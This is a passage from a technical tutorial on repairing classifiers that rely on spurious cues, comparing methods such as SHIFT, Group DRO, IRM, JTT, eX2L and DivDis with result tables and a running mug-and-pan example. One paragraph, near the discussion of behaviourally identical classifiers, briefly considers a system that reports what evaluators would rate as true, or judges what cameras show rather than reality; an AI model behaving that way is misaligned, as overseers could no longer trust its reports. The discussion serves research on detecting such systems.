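where y_k is the predicted probability of category k. The derivative measures how sensitive the predictions are to an entry, so the term is zero if greyness makes no difference. In the shop's linear classifier, forbidding material would add about 8.5λ to the loss on an ordinary ceramic mug while material has a weight of 2.94, and nothing once that weight is zero. No metal mugs are necessary, because the person supplies the information that the photographs lack.

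Stammer and colleagues compared this classifier with an ordinary convolutional network. They also tried correcting the network's heatmaps by marking the relevant objects in every training scene.

| Accuracy | Validation, 3 categories | Test, 3 categories | Validation, 7 categories | Test, 7 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Same, with corrected heatmaps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
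| Object-based classifier | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Same, with feedback on properties | 100% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

On the three-category version, correcting the heatmaps made the network focus on the right objects but hardly improved its accuracy, because it had been relying on the colour of the right cube. Feedback on properties helped much more.

The experiment is weaker evidence about material than it first appears, because the convolutional network's errors came mainly from the grey cube and the metal sphere caused it little difficulty. The feedback was also ideal, since it came from a simulated person who knew the true rule for every category. When the only feedback was to ignore grey, accuracy on category 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The categories are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen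 from about 96% to 83%. Forbidding one cue may have caused this drop, although the results varied considerably between training runs.

The search is also limited to the properties in the table, which are the ones the people who made the dataset thought of, such as material. The table has no column for a manufacturer's stamp on the base of a mug, so no explanation could include it.

### Sparse autoencoders

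A sparse autoencoder tries to find the columns by itself. Its input is usually not a picture but the activations of a network that someone wants to understand, meaning the numbers that one of its layers produces. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, whereas a sparse one describes it with more numbers than it started with and allows only a few of them to be non-zero at a time. A common version computes

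z = TopK(W_enc × (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

copy of h = W_dec × z + b_dec

where h is the list of activations, z is the list of features, the W's and b's are learned weights and offsets, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its copy. Because only a few features may describe each input, each tends to stand for a pattern that recurs, such as a handle or a glazed surface. Nothing guarantees that a person will recognise the pattern.

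*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, previously used mostly on language models, to the image patches in a vision transformer. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies a vision-language model that raises false alarms about accidents on building sites. It uses sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as there are activations, and 32 features active at once, to check whether the worker, the excavator and the spatial relation between them have their own features. This is the right check for a shortcut because the spatial relation determines whether there is a danger, while the presence of both is only a cue.

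Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned sparse autoencoders into a method of repair called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and keep the most important ones.
2. Have a person look at each of these and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
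3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

The classifier, a linear head on the small language model Pythia-70M, had to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession were completely correlated. The researchers found 67 important features. To interpret each one, they looked at the passages that activated it most in a large general collection of text, and at the words whose probability changed when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task, some because those features promoted words associated with women.

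The next table gives accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how often the answer matched gender, where 50% would mean no connection.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
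| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Judging individual neurons in the same way failed because almost none of them could be interpreted. Even choosing neurons with the help of balanced labels worked much less well than SHIFT. The concept bottleneck is an alternative to SHIFT that classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts.

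### Was the biographies task too easy?

Critics of this experiment object that words such as "she" and "Mr" reveal a person's gender, so a method that could only recognise single words would also succeed. They repeated the experiment, switching off only the ten unwanted features directly after the embedding, the step that turns each word or part of a word into numbers. Average accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy 72.3%, close to SHIFT's results with all 55 features switched off. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

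They then tried a simpler method without sparse autoencoders. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a linear head on an early layer of the same model. The head scored 93.7% on average and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with further training. The result depended on the layer, because a head trained on the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used averaged only 86.5%.

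The critics conclude only that this task can't show whether SHIFT is a good method. Later studies have had promising results on harder data, though still in fairly artificial settings. SHIFT also brings the gender cue to light, whereas deleting gendered words requires someone to suspect it already. However, a list of the words that best predict the label would probably have revealed the cue too, with almost no effort. A developer should try that kind of check before training a sparse autoencoder.

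There is no such list for photographs. The shop can't delete "ceramic" from one the way you can delete "she" from a text, so sparse autoencoders could be more useful for photographs.

### Tests on images

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares switching off sparse features with switching off ordinary neurons. CLIP classified the birds in Waterbirds and the men and women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair was the correlated cue. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature responded to pictures with the cue and to pictures without it, and switched off the features whose difference exceeded a threshold chosen on validation data. They did the same with neurons.

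| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22.4% | 77.8% |
| Best result with neurons | 22.4% | 78.9% |
| Best result with sparse features | 24.6% | 81.1% |

Sparse features did better, but the gains are small. The accuracies for CelebA change in steps of 1/180, so the worst group seems to have contained 180 pictures, and the gain is six more classified correctly. These are also the best results from 12 layers, so some of the improvement is probably luck. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, which is still too low for the Waterbirds classifier to be of much use.

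The method worked better on written words stuck onto pictures, which can mislead CLIP. Switching off 495 of 49,152 features raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one set of such pictures and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Defense-Prefix, an existing remedy that changes the text input instead, reached 83%, and the two together reached 88%. On two other sets the gains were 4 and 6 points. Written words are a compact cue, like the source tag on the horse pictures, and may be easier to isolate than a background or a material.

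The researchers had to suspect the cue in advance, because they needed to know which pictures contained it. To find a cue that nobody suspected, someone would have to look through the features, and many of them would be hard to judge. In a sample of 12,000 features from one of CLIP's late layers, only 1,322 had a clear effect on the output when the researchers turned them up. Others did almost nothing or affected hundreds of concepts at once.

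A sparse autoencoder never copies the activations perfectly, so it may also miss the cue altogether. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the part it failed to copy in the network's main pathway severely disrupted the language model. A cue in that part would have no feature to inspect. Training several autoencoders and combining them might help. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this idea partly by removing a spurious correlation. It compares the combination with one larger autoencoder that has the same total number of features, because extra features alone might explain an improvement.

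The image encoder is a sensible place to start looking for a spurious cue in a vision-language model. *SpurLens* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL. Their accuracy differed between pictures with and without a spurious cue by about as much as the whole model's did, although the difference varied widely between categories. Much of the fault therefore seems to arise before the language model is involved.

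*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to remove the need for a human judge. It maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and the connections between them, then uses this map to find spurious cues automatically. Its examples include freight cars and hummingbirds from ImageNet. It defines a spurious cue as a feature that the model relies on but that rarely occurs with the category in an unbiased environment. This definition covers a source tag, which real horses don't have, but not ceramic, because many mugs are ceramic in any environment.

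### Two classifiers that always agree

The hardest case is one in which two classifiers use different rules but give the same answer to every available input. Written out, C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs D if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in D

Suppose the shop has only its 475 ceramic mugs and 475 metal pans. One classifier follows material, the other recognises shape perfectly, and both are right on all 950 photographs. No measurement of their answers on these photographs can distinguish them. (Training a model to learn several rules on purpose can produce such a pair, but someone still has to choose between them.)

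Examining the classifiers' internal features could help. If switching off a "glazed surface" feature changes the first classifier's answers but not the second's, the first relies on material. However, it is hard to know what a feature represents. In these photographs, a feature that is active on every mug and on no pan could represent either ceramic or the shape of a mug. Seeing where in the picture the feature is active would help, since a feature for handles shouldn't respond to the plain side of a mug. Testing it on pictures of other objects would help more, because a feature that also responds to ceramic tiles probably doesn't represent the shape of a mug.

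SHIFT used outside material of this kind. Marks and colleagues interpreted their features with a general collection of text, which presumably mentions plenty of women who aren't nurses. The method probably didn't need this text to separate gender from profession, because a feature for female pronouns would have been recognisable from the biographies alone. Such a feature might in principle respond to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, but that would be an odd thing for a model to learn. This argument is less convincing for mugs, because a photograph doesn't show material in separate pixels the way a text marks gender with a separate word.

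If the shop can get outside pictures of metal mugs, it can run both classifiers on them and have a person label the ones on which they disagree, without looking inside either classifier. Internals matter more when nobody can obtain such examples, or when people can't tell which answer is right. Friedl and colleagues study an example of the second case, how to tell an honest system from one that reports what human evaluators would rate as true. Their theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it leaves open whether access to internals could guarantee honesty.

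Sparse autoencoders may not be enough for that, because a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to well-informed people" could be as hard to tell apart as the two systems themselves. The task should be easier if the unwanted rule depends on something that the intended rule doesn't need. For example, a classifier that is supposed to judge whether the valuables in a vault are safe might instead learn to judge whether the security cameras show them as safe. Its answers would then depend on features that represent the cameras, and anyone who found those features would have good reason to distrust it.

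## Repair when some training examples break the correlation

The shop's 50 conflict examples are the only training photographs that the material rule misclassifies, so most repairs try to increase their influence on training. The methods differ mainly in how many photographs someone must first label by material.

### Weighting the conflict examples

If the shop knows the material in every photograph, it can multiply each photograph's loss by a weight. Wiles and colleagues give the general formula:

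weight = wanted frequency of the group / its frequency in training

To make all four groups count equally, the shop would give each ceramic mug a weight of 0.25 / 0.475 = 0.53 and each metal mug a weight of 0.25 / 0.025 = 10. Only the ratio matters, so it can leave the 950 ordinary photographs at 1 and give each of the 50 conflict examples a weight of 19. The total weight is then 1,900. The material rule is right on 950 of this weight, or 50%, and the shape rule is right on 874 + 19 × 46 = 1,748, or 92%. Material is now uninformative about the label in the weighted data, and the best classifier uses shape.

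The price is that training now depends heavily on 50 photographs. A common measure of how much a weighted sample is worth is

effective number of examples = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

which gives 1,900² / 19,000 = 190. The shop could also throw photographs away until each group has 25, but that leaves only 100. Balancing the categories alone is cheaper because it needs no material labels, and *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier evidence that it can help weak groups. It would change nothing here, because the shop already has 500 mugs and 500 pans.

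Weighting works for a simple classifier with one weight per cue, but a large network can instead memorise the 50 conflict photographs. A photograph with score z in favour of the right label pushes on the network with strength 1/(1 + e^z), and the new weight multiplies this push by 19. For large z the result is about 19 × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.94)), so the weight has the same effect as lowering the score by 2.94. The network only has to memorise the conflict photographs a little more firmly. They then have almost no influence on it, and it can go on using material to classify every new photograph.

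### Group DRO and the need for regularisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues look for the network that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on the training examples in g)

Because the worst group can change during training, the usual algorithm keeps a weight q for each group and repeats three steps:

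1. Measure the loss on examples from a group.
2. Multiply that group's q by e^(η × loss), where η sets the speed, and rescale the q's so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network, with each group's loss multiplied by its q.

Suppose the classifier uses only material and gives its answer a score of 2.94. The loss is 0.05 on a ceramic mug and 2.99 on a metal one. If every q starts at 0.25 and η is 0.1, one round over all four groups raises the q of the two conflict groups to 0.29 and lowers the others to 0.21. The weights keep shifting until the groups' losses are about equal. Fixed weights correct only for the size of a group, whereas Group DRO also gives extra weight to a group that is hard for another reason, such as reflections on metal.

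Memorisation defeats this objective too, because a network with almost no loss on any training example has almost no loss on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds, their set of pictures in which the background is the correlated cue. They then tried two forms of *regularisation*, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One was an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared network weights to the loss, and they raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on test images.

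| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

Regularisation without Group DRO made accuracy on the worst group much lower. A network that can't memorise every image gets some wrong, and with ordinary training those are the rare ones. With the strong penalty, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Both measures are therefore needed, because regularisation makes training accuracy a fair guide to test accuracy and Group DRO ensures that the network gets the rare groups right.

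On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the correlated cue is gender, ordinary training and Group DRO with the usual settings both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3%. For a language model trained to classify whether two sentences contradict each other, early stopping also improved Group DRO, but a stronger L2 penalty did not.

Networks still generalise less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 points lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 1, this adds 0.20 for the shop's metal mugs and 0.05 for its ceramic mugs, so training gives more weight to the metal mugs,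 which have fewer examples.

Yi and colleagues object that minimising the worst group's loss can make training unstable, and propose a penalty on differences between groups instead. Their *conditional spurious variation* (CSV) is

CSV = average over labels of (highest loss − lowest loss among the cue values)

Conditional spurious variation (CSV) measures how much the model's loss depends on material once the category is fixed. A correlation shift provably can't raise the overall loss by more than the CSV. For example, if we count each error as a loss of 1, a model that is right on 99% of ceramic mugs and metal pans and on 60% of metal mugs and ceramic pans has a CSV of 39 points. It scores 97% on data like the training data, so it must score at least 58% after any correlation shift, and the true minimum is 60%. Adding the CSV to the ordinary loss lets a developer trade average accuracy against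 robustness, but estimating it requires at least one example of every combination of category and material.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with their red and green digits, needs a different kind of label. The developer divides the training data into *environments*, such as photographs from different shops, in which the link between material and category differs. IRM then looks for a representation for which the same head is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

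sum over environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss when all scores are multiplied by w, at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if making the classifier more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose material matches the category 95% of the time in one shop and 85% in another, while shape matches it 92% of the time in both. For a classifier that uses only material, the best weight is ln(95/5) = 2.94 in the first shop and ln(85/15) = 1.73 in the second. No single weight is best in both shops, so the penalty discourages the use of material. For a classifier that uses only shape, the best weight is ln(92/8) = 2.44 in both shops, so the penalty does not discourage the use of shape.

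The main argument against IRM is that a few environments may not be enough to expose every correlated cue. For example, the background could be a third cue that matches the category 85% of the time in the first shop and 95% in the second, independently of material. Material and background would each look unstable alone, but their sum would behave identically in both shops. A classifier that follows material and background when they agree, and shape when they don't, would be right 97.8% of the time in both. IRM would select this classifier over the shape rule because it has a lower loss and no penalty. In a third shop where neither material nor background is informative, the classifier would be right only 71% of the time. Data from that shop would have exposed the problem, but with more correlated cues the developer would need more environments.

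Memorisation is also a problem here. At a score of 10, the slope for one example is about −0.0005, so a network that has memorised its training data receives almost no penalty, however it handles new photographs.

### Explaining the cue in order to avoid it

*eX2L*, short for "eXplaining to Learn", is a 2026 method that uses heatmaps during training. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks side by side. One predicts the label and the other predicts the correlated cue, such as the background. For each image, a method called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that each network relies on. It averages the gradient of the answer over each of the last layer's feature maps, uses those averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

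label loss + λ_c × cue loss + λ_sim × similarity of the two heatmaps

so the label network has to look somewhere other than where the cue network looks. Unlike methods in which a person marks what an explanation should contain, eX2L only needs the value of the cue for every image.

Medina and colleagues compared eX2L with older methods on the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, with 20 random trials of the training settings and three runs. DANN, another older method, trains the encoder so that a second classifier can't predict which environment an image came from. Spawrious is a set of generated pictures of dog breeds on backgrounds that change between training and test. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The last row shows the version of eX2L that measures similarity by the mean absolute difference between heatmaps.

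| | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | CelebA | Spawrious (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9% / 23.7% | 33.0% / 25.1% | 95.6% / 39.6% | 77.4% / 54.9% |
| IRM | 89.2% / 84.4% | 65.1% / 64.6% | 91.2% / 82.0% | 64.7% / 35.2% |
| DANN | 90.7% / 85.4% | 67.3% / 66.4% | 92.2% / 80.9% | 76.8% / 55.4% |
| Group DRO | 90.5% / 86.0% | 66.1% / 63.8% | 91.9% / 84.1% | 77.7% / 54.4% |
| eX2L | 89.6% / 87.5% | 69.0% / 67.6% | 90.8% / 82.6% | 82.2% / 66.3% |

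On the first three data sets, the repairs differ by only a few points. eX2L gains most on Spawrious, where it leads DANN by 10.9 points, but its three runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 8.7 points) that this lead is only about 1.5 standard errors. Medina and colleagues also chose the similarity measures by testing 11 of them on Waterbirds and the coloured digits, so eX2L had more tuning than the other methods.

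Much of the benefit seems to come from balanced sampling. The version in the table reached 85.7% on the worst group of the Waterbirds validation set when training images were drawn equally from all groups, but 53.4% when they were drawn at random. On the coloured digits, switching to random sampling lowered the figure from 66.4% to 5.4%. The comparison doesn't include a network trained with balanced sampling alone, so it can't show how much the heatmap penalty adds.

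The Waterbirds figures also don't match those of Sagawa and colleagues, because Medina and colleagues divided the images into new environments. They list about 12% of the birds on land and 39% of the birds on water as waterbirds in both environments. The background therefore has the same correlation with the label in each, so IRM's penalty doesn't discourage the network from using it. Something else in the set-up must explain IRM's 84.4%. Their ordinary network scored 62.9%, far below the usual 97.3%, which makes every repair look better by comparison.

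Another difficulty for the shop is that the material covers the same pixels as the mug. A network trained to recognise ceramic would probably look at the mug's wall, and the penalty would push the label network away from it. The label network might move to the handle, which would help, or to the table behind the mug. CelebA has a similar overlap because hair is evidence for both the label and the gender cue. On that dataset, a more tolerant similarity measure matched Group DRO's 84.1%, but the stricter one did not. eX2L still did well on the coloured digits, where colour and shape share every pixel, so overlap does not always make it fail.

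The results also depended on the network. On Spawrious, eX2L's lead over Group DRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8 with the larger ConvNeXt-Base, and both methods beat ordinary training by at least 13 points. With AlexNet, a much older and less capable network, every method's worst-group accuracy was close to zero. eX2L also took about twice as long to train as the other methods.

In an earlier comparison, from 2021, Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including IRM. They also found that a good starting point, in this case pretraining on ImageNet, often helped, as did ordinary image alterations. The most consistent gains against a spurious correlation came from using a network that learned to change the cue in an image. For the shop, that would mean editing photos of some ceramic mugs to make the mugs look metal. However, the best method varied between data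 sets, and nobody could reliably choose it in advance.

### When only a small set has group labels

Labelling the material of 1,000 photographs takes an afternoon, but labelling millions may be too expensive. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that needs only a small labelled set:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
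2. Freeze the encoder.
3. Collect a set with equal numbers from every group.
4. Train a new linear head on that set.

This repair uses the balanced head from the check on autoencoders. It works only if the encoder retains information about shape, and experiments with frozen encoders suggest that encoders often do.

The balanced photographs should be kept out of the encoder's training. An encoder that has memorised the shop's 25 metal mugs may give them unusually clear representations, and a head trained on those could fail on new metal mugs. But if the shop sets aside a fifth of its photographs before training, it gets only five metal mugs and five ceramic pans, which limits the balanced set to 20 photographs for training a head with 64 weights. Photographing 50 more metal mugs and 50 more ceramic pans would probably help more than any change to the algorithm.

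In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) based a method on the separation. The method trains the encoder on one part of the data and the classifier on the other, and the only setting to tune is the fraction in each part. Nguyen reports that it compares favourably with Group DRO, which can overfit small groups, both when all the training data have group labels and when only the validation data do.

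Another option is to use a small labelled set to guess the missing labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* describes Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that trains a first network to predict the groups and then uses the predicted groups in Group DRO. In the shop, an employee could label 100 photographs by material and let a classifier label the rest. This might work well because material is easy to recognise.

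### Learning from a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use no group labels in training. Their method, JTT, trains a first model for a small number of steps T and collects the training examples it gets wrong, the error set E. It then trains a second model to minimise

λ_up × (total loss on E) + (total loss on all other examples)

A model that has not had time to memorise the data should take the shortcut, so its errors should mostly be conflict examples. In the shop, a first model that follows material gets exactly the 50 conflict examples wrong. Setting λ_up = 19 then gives the second model the same example weights as before, without anyone having to label material.

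If the first model trains too long, it memorises every training example and E is empty. JTT also fails if the first model already follows shape. The model's 80 errors then include 76 ordinary photographs in which the outline is misleading, such as mugs whose handles are hidden. With a weight of 19 on all 80, material is right on 95% of the total weight and shape on only 38%, so the second model would learn the shortcut that the first one had avoided. JTT trains the second model to avoid whatever the first relied on, whether that was the correlated cue or the intended property. It also gives extra weight to mislabelled photographs, because a sound first model's predictions don't match their labels.

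Liu and colleagues therefore chose T and λ_up using a small validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential. On average over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text data sets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to Group DRO, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. It did better than Learning from Failure, a similar method that trains both models at once and pushes the first towards easy examples. It also did better than a method that concentrates on the training examples with the highest current loss. JTT fixes its list of errors once, which makes training more stable.

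### Large learning rates

The learning rate is the size of the steps that training takes. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that raising it can reduce reliance on a correlated cue without any group labels in training. They increased it until training broke down or test accuracy dropped sharply. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across these learning rates, measured on the worst group for CelebA and on test sets where the cue is uninformative for the other datasets.

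| Data | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Two digits, the brighter one misleading | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Digit joined to a photograph, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer, pretrained | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Their explanation is that a large learning rate makes the network confidently wrong on conflict examples, which come to dominate the loss. Early in training, a network that has learned the easy cue gets ordinary examples right and conflict examples wrong, and a large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly. Suppose 95 ordinary examples each score +1 in favour of the right label and 5 conflict examples each score −1. The conflict examples account for 18% of the total loss. If the scores grow to +5 and −5, they account for 98%. The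 network is then, in effect, training on the conflict examples, and the large steps disrupt the parts of it that rely on the cue. With a small learning rate, it can memorise the conflict examples gradually and keep relying on the cue. In the ResNet-18 experiments, accuracy was highest in the runs where the conflict examples' peak share of the loss was largest.

Tuning other settings worked nearly as well as tuning the learning rate. On the coloured digits, tuning the batch size, the momentum, a penalty on large weights or one of two less common methods alone gave best accuracies between 89.7% and 91.8%, compared with 92.2% for the learning rate in the same experiment. Combining a large learning rate with an L2 penalty gave 94.3%. Barsbey and colleagues make a stronger claim about achieving robustness together with *compressibility*, the ability to delete much of the network without losing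 accuracy.

In these experiments, the intended property predicted the training label perfectly and the cue did not, but in the shop's photographs shape is right 92% of the time and material 95%. A larger learning rate might stop the network from memorising, but it would not favour shape, which is the less reliable predictor. The gain on CelebA was also small compared with Group DRO's gain using group labels. A developer should still tune the learning rate before testing other repairs, because a poorly tuned baseline makes any new method look good.

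### How a repair can mislead

Methods that train without group labels often still use them for tuning. Liu and colleagues present JTT as a way to train without group labels, while Medina and colleagues count it among the methods that require them. A developer with no group labels could not reproduce the published results, and a developer with a few might get more from using them to train a new head than for tuning.

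Tuning on a small validation set also makes the final score unreliable. Suppose the shop sets aside 200 photographs, including five metal mugs and five ceramic pans, and tries 20 settings. Suppose also that each setting's true accuracy is only 60% on conflict examples and nearly 100% on the rest. If the results are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one setting gets at least four of the five right in both the mug and pan groups, and so appears to have a worst-group accuracy of 80% or better. The shop needs more conflict examples for tuning, and separate ones that it uses only once, for the final test.

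A repair can also strengthen a different shortcut, which is known as the Whac-A-Mole problem. Suppose that the background in the shop's photographs matches the category 94% of the time, independently of material and shape. The best classifier for the original data follows whichever answer at least two of the three cues (material, shape and background) support. After the shop has weighted the conflict examples, material is useless, and the best classifier follows background (94%) rather than shape (92%) whenever they disagree.

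| Accuracy | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Metal mugs and ceramic pans | 86% | 94% |
| Objects on a misleading background | 87% | 0% |

The repaired model would pass the usual four-group test, because every group of label and material now scores 94%. The remedy is to form groups from both cues, but only about three of the 1,000 photographs have both a misleading material and a misleading background. The shop would have to take more photographs, for instance with the objects on other tables.

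Even a successful repair may lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with early stopping averaged 93.2%, about four points less than ordinary training with the usual settings. For the mugs and pans, switching from the material rule to the shape rule lowers average accuracy by three points if conflict examples stay at the 5% seen in training, and raises it only if they exceed 8% of the objects in use. Even at 5%, the shape rule misclassifies fewer metal mugs.

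### Choosing a repair

The table assumes that the shop also has a final test set, not used for training or tuning, with photographs from all four groups. In every case, the shop should report both average and worst-group accuracy.

| What the shop has | What to try | What else to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Material labels for every training photograph | Balanced weights or sampling first, then Group DRO with strong regularisation | Accuracy when the background or another cue misleads |
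| A small balanced set that the encoder has not seen | A new linear head on the frozen encoder | Whether the head can recognise shape at all; if not, retrain the encoder |
| Material labels for a validation set only | A larger learning rate, then JTT | How many of the first model's errors are conflict examples |
| Photographs from several shops with different links | Balanced sampling, with IRM as a further candidate | Accuracy on a shop left out of training |
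| Labels for a cue in its own part of the picture, such as the background | Balanced sampling, then eX2L | Where the label network looks instead |
| No material labels | A pretrained encoder and a well-tuned learning rate, while someone labels 100 photographs | Accuracy in each group as soon as the labels exist |

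## Repair when every training example fits both readings

Without its 50 conflict examples, the shop has 950 photographs whose labels fit the readings "mug" and "ceramic thing" equally well. The simple shape rule still misclassifies some of them, but a large network could learn to recognise shape well enough to match the material rule's perfect score.

### Why the labels cannot settle it

Reweighting can't favour such a network over the material rule. Both have practically zero loss on every photograph, so they tie under any weights. The shop also can't give metal mugs a quarter of the total weight, because the training set contains none. The other repairs fail too, because both classifiers fit every training example. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, but both classifiers are perfect on the two remaining groups. JTT gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong,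 but a first model that follows material gets none wrong. IRM penalises a cue whose reliability varies between environments, but material predicts the label perfectly in all of them.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the situation with a set of acceptable classifiers:

{ f : average loss of f on the training distribution ≤ ε }

For a small ε, all members of this set give nearly the same answers on any data from the training source. Training still returns one of them, usually the simplest (simplicity bias). Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier that detects the drain does worse on the patients it is supposed to find, those not yet treated.

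Choosing between the two readings can take very little extra information. If the shop has only two candidate rules, one labelled metal mug is enough to choose between them. But the shop first has to obtain both rules, and ordinary training doesn't provide both.

### Learning both rules and choosing one

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, needs a second set of photographs without labels, in which material and category are not completely correlated. It trains one encoder with two or more heads. Each head must fit the labelled photographs, and the heads must give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones. Training minimises

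Σ (ordinary loss of head i) + λ₁ × Σ I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ × Σ KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y))

where ŷ_i is head i's answer on an unlabelled photograph, I is the mutual information between two heads' answers, and KL measures how far a head's mix of answers is from an expected mix p(y). The last term stops a head from calling every unlabelled photograph a mug.

Suppose the unlabelled set has 100 photographs from each of the four groups. If both heads follow material, each head's answer reveals the other's, and the mutual information between their answers is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if one head always contradicts the other, because a head that reverses another's answers still uses the same cue. This is why DivDis doesn't simply reward disagreement. If one head follows material and the other follows shape, each of the four combinations of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is zero.

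To choose a head, DivDis finds the unlabelled photographs on which the heads differ most, a person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly. The photographs would be metal mugs and ceramic pans, which someone would otherwise have to search for. A person could also compare the heads' heatmaps. This works when the cues are in different places, as with a digit joined to a photograph, but not for material and shape, which share the same pixels.

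The main test used versions of standard data sets without their conflict examples. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. On completely correlated pairs of digits and photographs, DivDis scored over 75%, while ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT did no better than guessing.

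DivDis with 4 labelled examples from the target data also beat two alternatives that had 128. One added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to train a new head. But DivDis also used a set of unlabelled target images that the alternatives didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its loss. DivDis did worse than JTT on the ordinary version of CelebA, which has some conflict examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT tuned with group labels.

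### When conflict examples are rare

DivDis assumes that the correct rules give independent answers on the unlabelled data. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 new photographs from its usual source, and 25 show metal mugs and 25 show ceramic pans. The correct pair of rules, one based on material and the other on shape, disagrees on only those 50 photographs, so the mutual information between their answers is 0.71 bits. DivDis minimises mutual information, which favours a pair that disagrees on 500 photographs. The other 450 disagreements must come from something other than the difference between material and shape.

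In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define the mix rate as the share of photographs on which the rules disagree. They prove that when each rule labels half the photographs "mug", the correct pair of rules minimises DivDis's disagreement term only if the mix rate is exactly 50%. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement on every photograph, needs a mix rate of 100%.

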